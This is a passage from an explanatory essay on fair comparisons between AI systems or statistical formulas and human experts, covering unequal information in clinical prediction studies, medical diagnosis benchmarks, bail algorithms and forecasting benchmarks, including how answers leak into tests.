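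The reviews also drew on different studies, and Ægisdóttir's team found that the type of prediction and the setting where the data were gathered mattered too. Studies that supply plenty of information may also differ from the others in those respects, and with only 48 results, it is hard to tell which of these features was responsible.

### What an unequal comparison can show

Grove and Meehl defend their studies with unequal information much as Dawes and colleagues did. They argue that the bias is known to favor the clinicians, so it matters only when the clinicians win.

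Some simple algebra shows when this reasoning works. Let *A(a)* be the machine's score under its own conditions, *a*, and *H(h)* the humans' score under theirs, *h*. Let *c* be a common condition under which both could have taken the test. Then

*A(a) − H(h) = [A(c) − H(c)] + [A(a) − A(c)] − [H(h) − H(c)]*

The left side is the observed gap. The first bracket is the gap under common conditions, which is the gap required to support a claim about ability. The second is how much the machine gains from being tested under its own conditions instead of the common ones, and the third is how much the humans gain from theirs.

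In the example of the invented pharmacists, the common condition could be the text of the prescription alone. The model got its 90% from that text only, so its gain is zero. The equation then simplifies, and the model's lead on equal terms equals its observed lead plus whatever the pharmacists gained from their extra resources.

Suppose pharmacists with the database and the patient records score 85%, and the model leads by 5 points. If the resources added 7 points, the pharmacists would have scored 78% without them, and the model would have led by 12. As long as the resources didn't lower the pharmacists' score, the model's lead over pharmacists without them would be at least 5 points.

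Now suppose the pharmacists score 95%, 5 points above the model. Without their resources, they might have scored 95%, 90% or 78%, which would put the model 5 points behind, level or 12 points ahead. The pharmacists' win therefore doesn't show which side is better at judging a prescription from its text, although it limits their possible advantage to 5 points. The result is still useful to a hospital that already has the database and is choosing between its pharmacists and this model.

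The same reasoning applies when the machine has more. If extra information never hurts, the possible results are:

| Who knew more | Observed result | Result on equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Model wins by 5 | Model wins by at least 5 |
| The people | People win by 5 | People win by at most 5, and may lose |
| The model | People win by 5 | People win by at least 5 |
| The model | Model wins by 5 | Model wins by at most 5, and may lose |
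| Each knew something the other didn't | Either wins by 5 | Either could win by any amount |

The last row is why Grove's team threw such studies out.

In a 1947 study included in the review by Kuncel and colleagues, ability tests correlated .50 with later grades in a sample of 3,246 people. Predictions by interviewers who could see the test scores correlated only .41. The interviewers had more information but predicted less accurately, which is good evidence against them, provided that the interviews themselves didn't make their predictions worse.

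In a 1964 study, faculty ratings of 38 students correlated .74 with a measure of academic achievement, compared with .54 for a formula. But the faculty had seen a record of achievement that the formula didn't include. With that record, the formula might have done as well as the faculty. With only 38 students, chance could also explain much of the gap.

### Whether extra information can hurt

Extra information does not hurt an ideal predictor. Suppose that 100 prisoners look identical on paper and that 30 of them will violate parole. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Recht shows that the best forecast for people with identical data is the rate at which the event happens among them, here 30%, which scores 0.21.

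If an interview separates the prisoners into two groups of 50, one with a 10% violation rate and one with a 50% rate, forecasting those rates improves the score to 0.17. If the interview is worthless, both groups violate at 30%, and an ideal predictor notices this, keeps forecasting 30% and still scores 0.21. Someone who trusts the interview and forecasts 10% for one group and 50% for the other scores 0.25, the same score as forecasting 50% for everyone.

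Comparing the same people's predictions with and without an interview shows directly which kind of predictor they are. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) did this with 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each interviewed a fellow student for twenty minutes, asking their own questions, and then predicted that student's grade average for a particular semester. They knew the student's earlier grade average and had heard that it was the best single statistical predictor. Sixty-eight also predicted the grade average of a second student, whom they didn't interview.

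People's predictions correlated .31 with actual grades after an interview and .61 without one. The earlier grade average alone correlated .65, so it outperformed the people by .04 with equal information and by .34 when they also had an interview. The lower-bound argument implies that the gap with equal information should be at least .34, which is wrong here because the interview lowered the people's correlation by .30.

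On Grove's scale, the same people would count as losing decisively to the formula when they had an interview (a gap of about 0.45) and as tying with it when they didn't (about 0.07). At least some of the formula's 63 wins may also be partly due to people handling interviews and other material badly.

In one version of the experiment, the interviewee secretly answered the second half of the questions by a nearly random rule based on the first letters of each question's last two words. Interviewers in this version predicted no worse than the others and found the interview just as informative, so bad interviews don't explain the result. Dana and colleagues think that people can make sense of almost any answers and that irrelevant details make them rely less on the good information they have.

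The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The first experiment had only five interviewees, two of whom took part for two semesters, so the correlations depend on seven grade averages. In a second experiment, with eight new interviewees, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one. Their predictions correlated .28 with grades after watching an interview and .26 without one, so the interviews neither hurt nor helped. The interviews may have done no harm because the earlier grade average was a weaker predictor for these interviewees, at .37, so the students had less good information to be distracted from.

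Interviews can also be useless without being harmful. Dana and colleagues recount that in 1979 a Texas medical school had to admit 50 extra applicants it had rejected, largely because of their interviews. By the end of a postgraduate year, they had done about as well as those accepted at first.

People seem largely unaware that such information can make them less accurate. When Dana and colleagues described the experiment to 169 other students, 57% thought they would predict more accurately after an interview with random answers than after no interview. So in a best-effort comparison, giving baseliners everything they ask for might lower their score. A tester can check this by having some of them work without the extra material, as Dana and colleagues did.

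The direction-of-bias argument can be partly rescued by comparing the people and the machine with the extra facts given to both, rather than withheld from both. The machine's lead on these equal terms would be its observed lead plus whatever it gained from the facts. The observed lead is therefore still a lower bound as long as the facts would not hurt the machine, whether or not they hurt the people.

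Extra facts probably wouldn't make an equation less accurate if it was fitted to many past cases, because a useless fact would get a weight close to zero. With fewer cases, the equation can pick up chance patterns in the new facts and get worse. The assumption that extra facts don't hurt is even less safe for a language model reading a long patient record, since nobody sets the weight it gives each fact. A tester would have to check whether the model does better with the full record or with a short summary.

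*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* describes a trial of treatment for self-injury in which a machine-learning model was also given clinicians' predictions. On its own, the model was correct for 67% of the patients, and the clinicians who treated them were correct for 63%, a difference well within chance. With the clinicians' predictions added, the model was correct for 65%. The clinicians had spent an average of four hours on each patient, but their predictions contained little that the model could use. The sample was small and each figure had a margin of error of about eight points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

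Studies that gave people and formulas the same information avoid this problem, because they require no assumption about the effect of extra facts. Formulas outperformed people by about as much in these studies as in the others.

### The problems to which Meehl's result applies

Recht goes further, arguing that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition". In Meehl's contests, predictors use machine-readable data to choose among a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole. Judges score the predictions by average accuracy, and the future must resemble the past. Under those conditions, as in the example of the 100 prisoners, the best prediction for each group of people with the same data is a statistic about that group. Recht calls the game rigged because its rules favour statistical methods.

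The argument shows only that the best possible rule is statistical. A real formula has to estimate the rates from past cases, and may do so badly. Wittman's scale for predicting the results of electroshock therapy had weights set by judgement, and the mathematics didn't guarantee that it would beat a psychiatrist. Grove's team found 65 ties, which would have been impossible if formulas won by definition. Only the studies could show that even crude rules are usually good enough.

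The choice of cut-off score matters, as Recht's account of Burgess's parole study shows. Recht predicts success for everyone with at least ten favourable facts and failure for the rest. The predictions of success are right 86% of the time and the predictions of failure 51%. Neither psychiatrist did better on either count. The figures in Meehl's book fit a lower cut-off. A formula can't determine which cut-off is better, because that depends on whether the parole board is more worried about releasing a man who will reoffend or about holding one who won't.

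Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Dana and colleagues point out that an employer might accept a few more ordinary mistakes to avoid ever hiring someone disastrous. An interviewer who was good at spotting such candidates could then be worth having, even if less accurate overall than the formula. The employer would still need to check whether the interviewer can spot them.

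The condition about machine-readable facts has changed the most since 1954. Meehl assumed that someone would have to convert a patient's manner or a prisoner's story into ratings before a formula could use them. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records. Testers can therefore reach information parity more often by giving the machine the information that people have. When they can't, as with a physical examination, they have to withhold that information from the people, so the comparison covers less of the job.

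Researchers disagree somewhat about how long a formula stays accurate. Recht warns that statistical rules become less accurate as populations change, and that medical risk scores can remain in use for decades after this happens. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about hiring, where they know of no evidence that changing jobs have made experts better than equations. They note that a weighted sum still predicts well unless a factor that used to predict good performance starts to predict poor performance.

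Both could be right. If twice as many parolees reoffend as when a table was made, the table's probabilities will be badly off even though it still ranks the men in the right order. A clinician who has noticed the change might then give better probabilities than the table without ranking the men any better. A test on old cases would miss this advantage.

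## Access to facts and tools in diagnosis and bail decisions

Language models can read the same records as a doctor, so a tester can now often give both the same written case. The tester must still decide what else the doctor may consult. Doctors at work have reference books, a search engine and colleagues, and studies of diagnosis differ in how many of these they allow. In bail hearings, by contrast, judges see things about a defendant that no algorithm receives, and nobody finds out how the defendants they jail would have behaved if released.

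### Microsoft's test of sequential diagnosis

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced that its MAI-DxO system had solved 85.5% of a set of difficult medical cases, compared with 20% for 21 practising physicians. The underlying study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), used 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from hospital conferences at which an expert reasons through a puzzling case in front of colleagues.

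Earlier tests with these cases presented all the findings at once. This one first gives the solver two or three sentences. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, hasn't improved on antibiotics. The solver can then ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the solver asks for it specifically. It does not interpret results. If the solver orders a test that the published case never mentions, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because solvers in pilot studies could tell from the answer "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

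Another model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as correct, since the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. The study also estimated what each solver spent. Each visit cost $300, regardless of the number of questions, and test prices came from a large US health system's 2023 list.

| Solver | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
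| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is software that makes one model play five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* repeated the claim that the system was four times better than experienced doctors and much cheaper. That is true of the setting that scored 79.9%, but the setting that scored 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians.

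o3 scored 78.6% with a short, plain prompt, so the elaborate software doesn't explain the AI's lead. The choice of cases doesn't explain it either. The physicians worked only on the newest 56 cases, while the AI scores cover all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised many of the answers.

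Every patient in the test was seriously ill, so it can't measure how often either side would diagnose a healthy person with a disease. It wouldn't penalise a doctor for suspecting a rare tumour in every patient with a headache.

### What the physicians could not consult

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The published cases are online, so the physicians could have found the answers by searching. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, and the study was meant to measure the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities" rather than those of a chatbot.

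In *AI vs doctors*, a post on a *BMJ* blog, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that such conditions remove much of the complexity of real practice. Nori and colleagues concede much of this, noting that doctors normally look things up, ask colleagues and refer hard cases to specialists. Their 21 physicians were all generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would usually send the patient to an oncologist rather than try to identify the cancer herself.

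Physicians might find the published answer through a search engine, which is a good reason to block search engines but a weaker reason to ban everything else. A textbook printed before the case appeared can't contain the answer, and a colleague who hasn't read the case can't repeat it. The study could have allowed both, but it would no longer have measured what one physician knows unaided.

An earlier Google study, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), gives some idea of how much the ban mattered. In it, 20 specialists in internal medicine diagnosed 302 cases from the same journal series. Each clinician first listed three to ten possible diagnoses for a case without help. For each case, one clinician then revised the list using search engines and standard references, while another could also use Google's model.

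| | Correct diagnosis listed first | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians, after searching | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Searching seems to have added 8 to 11 points. The true effect on complete lists is probably near the bottom of that range, because the unaided row combines both groups, and the group that later searched already scored higher before searching. Some of the improvement may also have come from spending another seven minutes reviewing the case.

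Few of these clinicians can have found the published article, since otherwise far more than 44.5% of their lists would have included the answer. But they weren't trying to beat a machine on a benchmark, and a physician in Microsoft's study might have searched harder.

If search had added ten points in Microsoft's study too, the physicians would have scored about 30%, still 50 points behind the cheaper setting of MAI-DxO. Search might help more when a doctor has to choose the tests as well as interpret them, but it would need to add 60 points to close the gap. The ban therefore probably exaggerated the AI's lead without creating it. The absence of specialists could matter more, but neither study measured its effect. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

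The scoring in the Google study also gave the model more chances to include the right diagnosis, because its prompt asked for ten diagnoses, while the clinicians listed about seven on average after searching. When only the first diagnosis counts, the model's lead over clinicians who could search shrinks from about 15 points to five, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Doctors with their usual resources

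In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty US physicians, about half of them still in training, had an hour to work through as many of six cases as they could. All of them could consult the resources they normally used, such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference service. The cases were based on real patients but had never been made public, so searching would not turn up the answers. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4.

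Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final answer. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The median score was 74% for doctors with the usual resources and 76% for doctors who also had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors could look things up and still did worse than the model, so a lack of references can't explain this result. The size of the model's lead is less certain, because it is based on three runs of six cases and the estimated difference of 16 points has a margin of error of 14. The researchers had also refined GPT-4's prompt over several rounds, whereas the doctors who used GPT-4 wrote their own.

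People evidently don't get the full benefit of a tool just by having access to it. In the Google study, too, clinicians using the model had the right diagnosis on 51.8% of their lists, a lower share than the model achieved alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the trial by Goh and colleagues rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. It adds that nobody tested the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A human baseline described as giving "access to the same tools" can therefore involve very unequal use of them.

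The gap was much larger on questions about what to do next for a patient. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on five cases that doctors had worked through in an earlier study. The published version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), reports median scores of 89% for the model, 34% for doctors using conventional resources and 41% for doctors who also had GPT-4. The doctors' scores came from the earlier study, so nobody graded both sets of answers together, blind to their source.

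### The same emergency records for both sides

Brodeur and colleagues graded answers blind in their most realistic experiment, which used patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. They picked 80 admitted patients at random from a two-week period, and the published analysis covers 76 of them. At three stages of each patient's visit, OpenAI's o1 and two internal medicine specialists received the same text from the patient's record and each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

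Two other physicians had read each patient's complete record, including later visits, to establish the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Software had stripped away differences in style, and the graders hardly ever guessed correctly whether a list came from a person or a model. The figures show how often a list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close:

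| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is a good matched comparison. Its main weakness is that only two physicians represent the whole profession. At the second stage their scores differed by nine points, nearly the gap between the better physician and o1. Both were also specialists in internal medicine, while the first two stages cover work that emergency doctors do every day.

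The 2024 version called the model's performance superhuman in its title and throughout. The version *Science* published in April 2026 dropped that word from the title. It still reports that the model outperformed physicians, but warns that clinicians had tidied up some of the study's other cases, which may make AI look better than it would on messy hospital data.

As of late 2026, OpenAI has replaced GPT-4, o1 and o3 with much stronger models, so repeating any of these tests would probably favour the AI more. Newer models don't change what the doctors were allowed to use or which facts someone had already gathered for both them and the AI.

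### Facts that someone else had gathered

Written cases mostly test the ability to combine data, because a clinician has already chosen and recorded the facts. Holt made the same criticism of the early contests, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their trial did not test interviewing patients.

They tried to make the cases less revealing. For example, they replaced the term "livedo reticularis", which points to a small number of diseases, with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash. Even so, the reader learns that there is a rash and that somebody considered it important, whereas the doctor who first saw the patient had to look at the skin to find it.

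The emergency records contained even more of other people's work. The nurse's entry included a presumptive diagnosis, and later entries included the treating doctors' assessments and plans. Both sides read the same entries, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But o1's 81.6% at admission partly reflects the work of the doctors who had already examined the patients. The study didn't score those doctors, so it can't show whether o1 would have done better in their place.

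Microsoft's test does measure part of data collection, because solvers have to decide what to ask. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered toxins available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and solved the case for $795.

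Thinking of that question took diagnostic skill. But the Gatekeeper had the case file and was set up to answer accurately, while a patient in that position might well deny it.

A few studies have made the AI conduct the interview. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025), Google's AMIE system and 20 primary care doctors interviewed actors who played patients in 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. However, all the interviews took place by text chat, which is an unfamiliar way for most doctors to see patients. Much like a ban on search, this format also restricted the doctors' tools, because they couldn't hear, see or physically examine the patients.

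Trained actors also describe their symptoms more reliably than the public does. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked them to work out what might be wrong. When models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The people consulting models often left out details the models needed. The models were of GPT-4o's generation, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details, but scores on written cases wouldn't measure that.

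### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

At a bail hearing, a New York judge has a few minutes to decide whether someone who has just been arrested should wait for trial at home or in jail. State law allows the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant won't return to court. The judge sees the charge and the criminal record, and also sees in person how the defendant behaves and whether any relatives have come, which no database records.

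*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City's judges with an algorithm that predicts this risk. The study's data covered 758,027 defendants whom judges could have released or jailed between 2008 and 2013. The judges released nearly three-quarters of them. The algorithm used the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

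The judges therefore had more facts than the algorithm. By the argument about the direction of bias, a win for the algorithm should still be informative. A second difficulty is determining who won. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody can know whether he would have missed his court date if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this difficulty, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes researchers see. The Pennsylvania parole study had the same problem.

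Researchers cannot safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have acted on facts missing from the record. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge releases the 70 whose families have come to court and jails the 30 who are alone. Seven of the 70, or 10%, fail to return. An algorithm without data on the families would predict that only three of the other 30 would fail to return. If defendants without family support fail to return 40% of the time, the true number is 12, and a researcher who trusted the prediction would wrongly conclude that the judge had jailed 30 low-risk people.

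Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges at the same courthouse see similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 such defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and use the algorithm to pick the ten with the highest predicted risk. If six of those ten failed to return, jailing all ten would have left 80 people free and 12 failures, two fewer than under the strict judge. The researchers know these outcomes because the lenient judge released all 90.

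In the real data, the second most lenient fifth of judges had a jailing rate 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth, and 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Jailing the same number of extra defendants, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have reduced failures by 20.1%. Using the same risk ordering to match the judges' 9.9% reduction would have raised the jailing rate by only 2.8 points.

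This comparison is convincing, but it tests something narrower than replacing judges. The algorithm chooses only among people whom a lenient judge has already agreed to release, so it benefits from what that judge noticed in the courtroom. The method also can't test the algorithm's decisions about people whom even lenient judges jail.

The larger estimates come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranked every defendant. The city could have jailed as many people as before with 24.7% fewer failures to appear, or jailed 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants, if released, would have failed to appear at the same rate as released defendants with similar records. If the judges had good reasons for jailing them that the data don't show, the gains would be smaller.

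One finding does not depend on such an assumption. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. If judges were using private information to identify the safe defendants in this group, they had little success.

Judges might also have had other aims, such as preventing violence, and scoring them on court attendance alone would then be unfair. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm's ranking could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in who was jailed.

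### Whether judges' private information improves their overrides

Cities that adopt such an algorithm generally let judges overrule it. Judges can then use what they see in court, as an observer could use the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how well judges do this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* examines pretrial decisions in a US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, along with reports detailing the information behind them, such as earlier arrests and convictions. They therefore had all the information the algorithm used, its conclusion and their own impressions. If extra information reliably helped people, the judges should have beaten the algorithm easily.

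When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 people, 20 of whom would miss court or commit a crime. A judge who jails ten of the 100 at random will stop about two of the 20 and needlessly jail about eight other people. Her private information is useful only if she regularly does better than that.

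*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that the remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and that their overrides improved both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events. So the courtroom contains useful facts that the algorithm lacks, but most judges miss them or give other facts too much weight.

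Courthouse News reports a much lower figure for bad judgement from a study of New York judges, in which the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The two results are compatible because Rambachan's figure is a minimum and counts only judges whose errors follow a detectable pattern. A judge whose overrides are random might show no such pattern but would still do worse than an algorithm that predicts reasonably well.

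The choice of reference group matters because judges vary in how well they perform. Comparing the algorithm with the average judge would suggest that the city should forbid overrides, while comparing it with the best tenth of judges would suggest allowing them. A city could instead let only judges with good records overrule the algorithm, provided that they keep outperforming it in later cases.

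## What was known when: forecasting and leaked answers

In forecasting, information parity requires both sides to answer on the same date, or at least to use only what people could have known on that date. Unlike doctors reading the same patient record a week apart, forecasters who consider the same question a week apart usually have different facts, because each can read the news up to the day they answer, and a week's news may settle the question.

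Comparing Brier scores shows how much accuracy a forecaster can gain by answering late. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a crowd answers ten questions on 1 June, such as whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by the end of the month. It gives each event a 60% chance, and six of the ten happen. Its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model answers the same questions on 8 June, after news reports have revealed the answers to five of them, three yes and two no. The model gives those five 100% or 0%. Its judgement is no better than the crowd's, so it gives the other five 60%, and three of them happen. It scores 0 on the first five and 0.24 on the rest, an average of 0.12. The model looks twice as accurate as the crowd, but the crowd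 would also have scored 0.12 if it had answered on 8 June.

The effect is smaller on real questions, many of which are nearly settled from the start. On a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price serves as the crowd's forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared market prices ten days apart on 3,175 questions. The earlier prices scored 0.0843 and the later ones 0.0767, so ten days of news improved the score by about 0.008.

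### A test on past questions

The first system to come close to a human crowd was tested on events that had already happened. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 914 yes/no questions from five forecasting platforms. All opened in June 2023 or later, after the stated end of the models' training data.

For each question, the researchers chose up to five dates for simulated forecasts. Their software searched for news published between the question's opening and the simulated date, and versions of GPT-4 turned summaries of the articles into a probability. The researchers then compared that probability with the crowd's forecast on the same date.

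The researchers spaced the dates between each question's opening and its scheduled closing date. Spacing them only up to the day the answer became known could have given away answers. A question like "Will this rocket lift off before May?" resolves early only if the rocket lifts off, so closely spaced dates would have hinted at a yes.

The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, where lower is better. Without news, the best model scored 0.208. The system did slightly better than the crowd, 0.240 against 0.247, on the 22% of forecasts where the crowd was unsure, the date was early and the search had found at least five relevant articles.

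The answers to some questions could be deduced from their inclusion in the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Since the test included only questions resolved by January 2024, the answer had to be yes. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the dataset was like this. If the system had exploited every such question, its overall score would have improved by about 0.007 (3.8% of 0.179). The leak could only have helped the system, so it can't explain the crowd's overall win. But it could account for the system's entire win on the selected forecasts, which was also by 0.007.

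### ForecastBench and the market price

The answers to a test about future events can't leak, because they don't exist yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software uses datasets to generate the other half, such as whether a share price will rise or whether protests in Niger will become more frequent.

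In July 2024, two groups of people answered 200 of the questions. Five hundred members of the public each spent an hour on 20 of them. Thirty-nine superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, had nine days. They began alone, and about halfway through they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. Teams entering models received the questions 24 hours before the deadline and had to answer 1,000 of them, to prevent them from doing the work by hand. A model needs far less than a day, so the shorter deadline probably had little effect on the models' scores. The table gives the Brier scores, using the median forecast for each group of people.

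| | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.074 | 0.118 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.089 | 0.153 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.107 | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.136 |

The price was the market's forecast on the day ForecastBench drew up the questions, ten days before the deadline. The human forecasters had it too. Dominus found it attached to all 90 market questions in the human set, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." It is therefore fairer to compare the human forecasters with the version of Claude that saw prices.

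A forecaster who has the market price can do well by copying it. Copying works especially well on unresolved market questions, because ForecastBench scores those forecasts by their distance from the market's latest price. To see how much forecasters added to the price, Dominus looked only at resolved questions, using the Brier Index, a 0–100 scale on which higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 if they had submitted the price unchanged, so most of their changes to it evidently made it worse.

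Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, but ForecastBench compares each forecast with the price on the day of the deadline, which is ten days newer than the one it supplied. Measured against the supplied price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than they would have by copying it.

### The standings in late 2026

AI forecasters have since caught up. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In August it scored 76.6 on the Brier Index for those questions, against 75.6 for the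 superforecasters.

The superforecasters' score still came from their forecasts of July 2024. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that improving machines were being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. It added that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", which understates the group stage that Karger and colleagues describe.

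The more serious difficulty is that the superforecasters and the current systems answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. Someone who knows only the correct odds expects to score 0.25 on events with a 50% chance but 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. ForecastBench therefore subtracts the market's score on each question. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on later questions.

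The difference between those margins, 0.0047, is smaller than the value of ten days' news. Comparing the margins is also fair only if the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the difference understates Cassi's lead, but Cassi may have no lead if they have become less accurate.

An old human score can change without any new human forecasts. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though Dominus shows that their margin over the market stayed the same. The conversion to the 0–100 scale depends on the average difficulty of the questions, and newer questions were harder for the market. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

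The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by recruiting people for every tournament. In the spring round described in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters and the bots were scored on the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The timing may have favoured the bots slightly, because a professional who answered on the first day and never returned would have missed some news.

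Metaculus compares the team of professionals with a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions. On a yes/no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
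|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome 41% when the professionals gave it 50%. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 49.9%. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The choice of bots also mattered a good deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

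The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots together. On 20 August 2026, a bot led and AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He is less sure how well they do on other kinds, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

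These results show that the best systems forecast about as accurately as the best people, but not that they could do so without people's forecasts. Good Judgment recounts a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. This needn't matter to someone who only wants accurate forecasts, but such a system might do considerably worse if nobody were betting.

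### How answers leak into tests on past events

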